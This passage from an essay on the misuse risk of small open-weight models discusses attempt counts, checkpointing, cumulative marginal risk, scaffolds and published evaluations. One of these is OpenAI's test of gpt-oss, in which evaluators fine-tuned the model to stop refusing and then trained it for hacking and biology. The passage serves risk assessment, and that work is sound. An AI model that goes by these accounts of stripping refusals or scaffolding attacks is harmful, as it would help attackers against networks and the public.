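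The team fitted this curve to gpt-oss's results on professional hacking puzzles and estimated that 75% coverage would take 367 attempts. They thought 367 attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code on private machines, but would probably deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system. The estimate may be too low, because the formula always approaches 100% coverage as attempts increase. If the model can't solve some of the puzzles, actual coverage will level off below 100%.

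One very hard step has the same effect on a chain. A model that gets each of 44 steps right 90% of the time completes the chain about 1% of the time, so it needs about 70 attempts for an even chance of completing it at least once. Adding a step that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts raises that to about 70,000. If the model can't do that step at all, no number of attempts is enough, although a person or a larger model might do it instead.

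### Saving progress

Attackers don't always have to start over after a failure. If the model can reliably save its progress, a long task becomes a series of short ones. Suppose a task has ten stages and the model has a 63% chance of completing each, which again gives a 1% chance of completing all ten without a failure. If every failure sends the model back to the start, it needs an average of 268 attempts at individual stages to finish. If it can save its progress after each stage, it needs an average of 16.

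Sceptics can reply that reliable checkpoints are rare outside software. A checkpoint needs a correct test of whether the stage succeeded and a saved state that doesn't change. An attacker studying a copy of a program on a private computer may have both. On a live network, defenders can block the entry point or change a password between attempts. In a laboratory, a failed stage can use up the material produced by the previous stage, and a mistake may go unnoticed until much later. Checkpoints therefore weaken the sceptics' argument most for offline work on software and least for physical work.

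### Far behind, but possibly far enough

Small models do much worse than frontier models on long tasks, but their danger depends on whether they have the capability a particular harm requires, not on how far behind they are.

Some safety policies use absolute thresholds of this kind. OpenAI rates a model "High" if its abilities would significantly increase the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. It calls for a safety margin specific to open models, because developers can do little to prevent misuse after releasing the weights.

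Evaluators also look at marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. This measure is sensible for a single release, but small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 7%, which might look acceptable each time, the total risk would nearly double. Bengio et al. and Wallace et al. both warn about this accumulation. Wallace et al. add that even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

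Small models' lag behind the frontier still matters for defence. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. By the time a small model can find a flaw, defenders may have repaired it. This helps protect software whose owners install updates promptly, but it offers less protection to neglected systems or to people who receive convincing fraudulent messages.

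### Old weights, new scaffolds

A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open models have "no undo button" and argues that people may notice a dangerous threshold only after someone has released and misused a model that crosses it. The smallest versions of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* can run offline on a phone.

A test at release therefore measures what a model can do with the scaffolds available then, and the same model may be able to do more with later ones. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outsiders using scaffolds found greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had.

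Sceptics might argue that attackers will switch to newer models. Palisade Research's tests support this, since one Qwen model did much better than its same-sized predecessor in the same scaffold. If training keeps bringing larger gains than scaffolds do, scaffolding will account for less of the added danger. But that would not make small models any safer, and attackers can often reuse an improved scaffold with the next model.

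### What evaluators have tested

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss went further than most in imitating a determined attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computation, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained one version for biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another for hacking, with 264 practice puzzles.

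To assess hacking ability, the team tested the models on professional-level puzzles and on five simulated networks that required a sequence of steps. The trained model did slightly better than the original on the puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. On the networks, every model, including OpenAI's closed model o3, scored zero without hints. The team expected that a security professional could solve all five.

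Most failures came from weak general agentic skills rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, made tool calls the software couldn't read, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches. This strongly supports the sceptics' claim about long tasks, at least for the models of August 2025. But because every model scored zero, the test couldn't show which was closest to succeeding.

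The team also tried to improve gpt-oss with more than reinforcement learning alone. In one method, the model proposed several next actions at every step and picked the best. In another, it trained on successful runs by a stronger model. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, and that other researchers had got better results by having separate agents handle subtasks and track progress. Scaffolds can also repair some of the failures the team describes, such as malformed tool calls.

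In biology, the trained model answered many written questions well but fell short of the expert standard for finding errors in laboratory procedures. On outside tests, it performed about as well as o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded from the results that the model did not reach High in either field.

These results are all for gpt-oss-120b, which is not a small model. The 20-billion-parameter version received no such training. Because the larger version is more capable, its scores are probably a reasonable upper limit for the smaller one, but not for small models released later.

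Other evaluators had tested even fewer ways to improve an agent. In May 2025, Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations of hacking agents. Most allowed repeated attempts, up to 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two varied the number of steps. None let the agent rewrite its instructions after a failure, train on its own successes or redesign its scaffold.

The table compares three assessments of open models by how far they tested the conditions that matter for the sceptics' argument.

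| Assessment | Model | Long tasks | Extra compute | Tuned scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b (not small) | Five simulated networks | Repeated attempts at puzzles, plus costly training | Mostly basic tools |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (small) | None, only short puzzles | Eight hours on one data-centre chip | Yes |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (very large) | Network attack with 32 steps | 100 million tokens per run | No |

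UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3, a very large model, could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. They based this on its one complete run on the same 32-step network.

Evaluators have also started to examine much smaller models. Bengio and colleagues write that malware that relies on an outside AI service stops working properly if the provider suspends the account. Malware with a built-in model would avoid this, but they considered current models too large. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility using seven open models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, chosen partly because such models can run on embedded systems.

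Palisade's experiment comes closer to testing small models on a long task, but its targets were easy and it did not compare scaffolds. None of these assessments combined a long attack, a generous compute budget and a scaffold tuned to the weaknesses of a current small model. A low score under conditions that were easier for the defender is therefore weak evidence that a small model would fail with all three.
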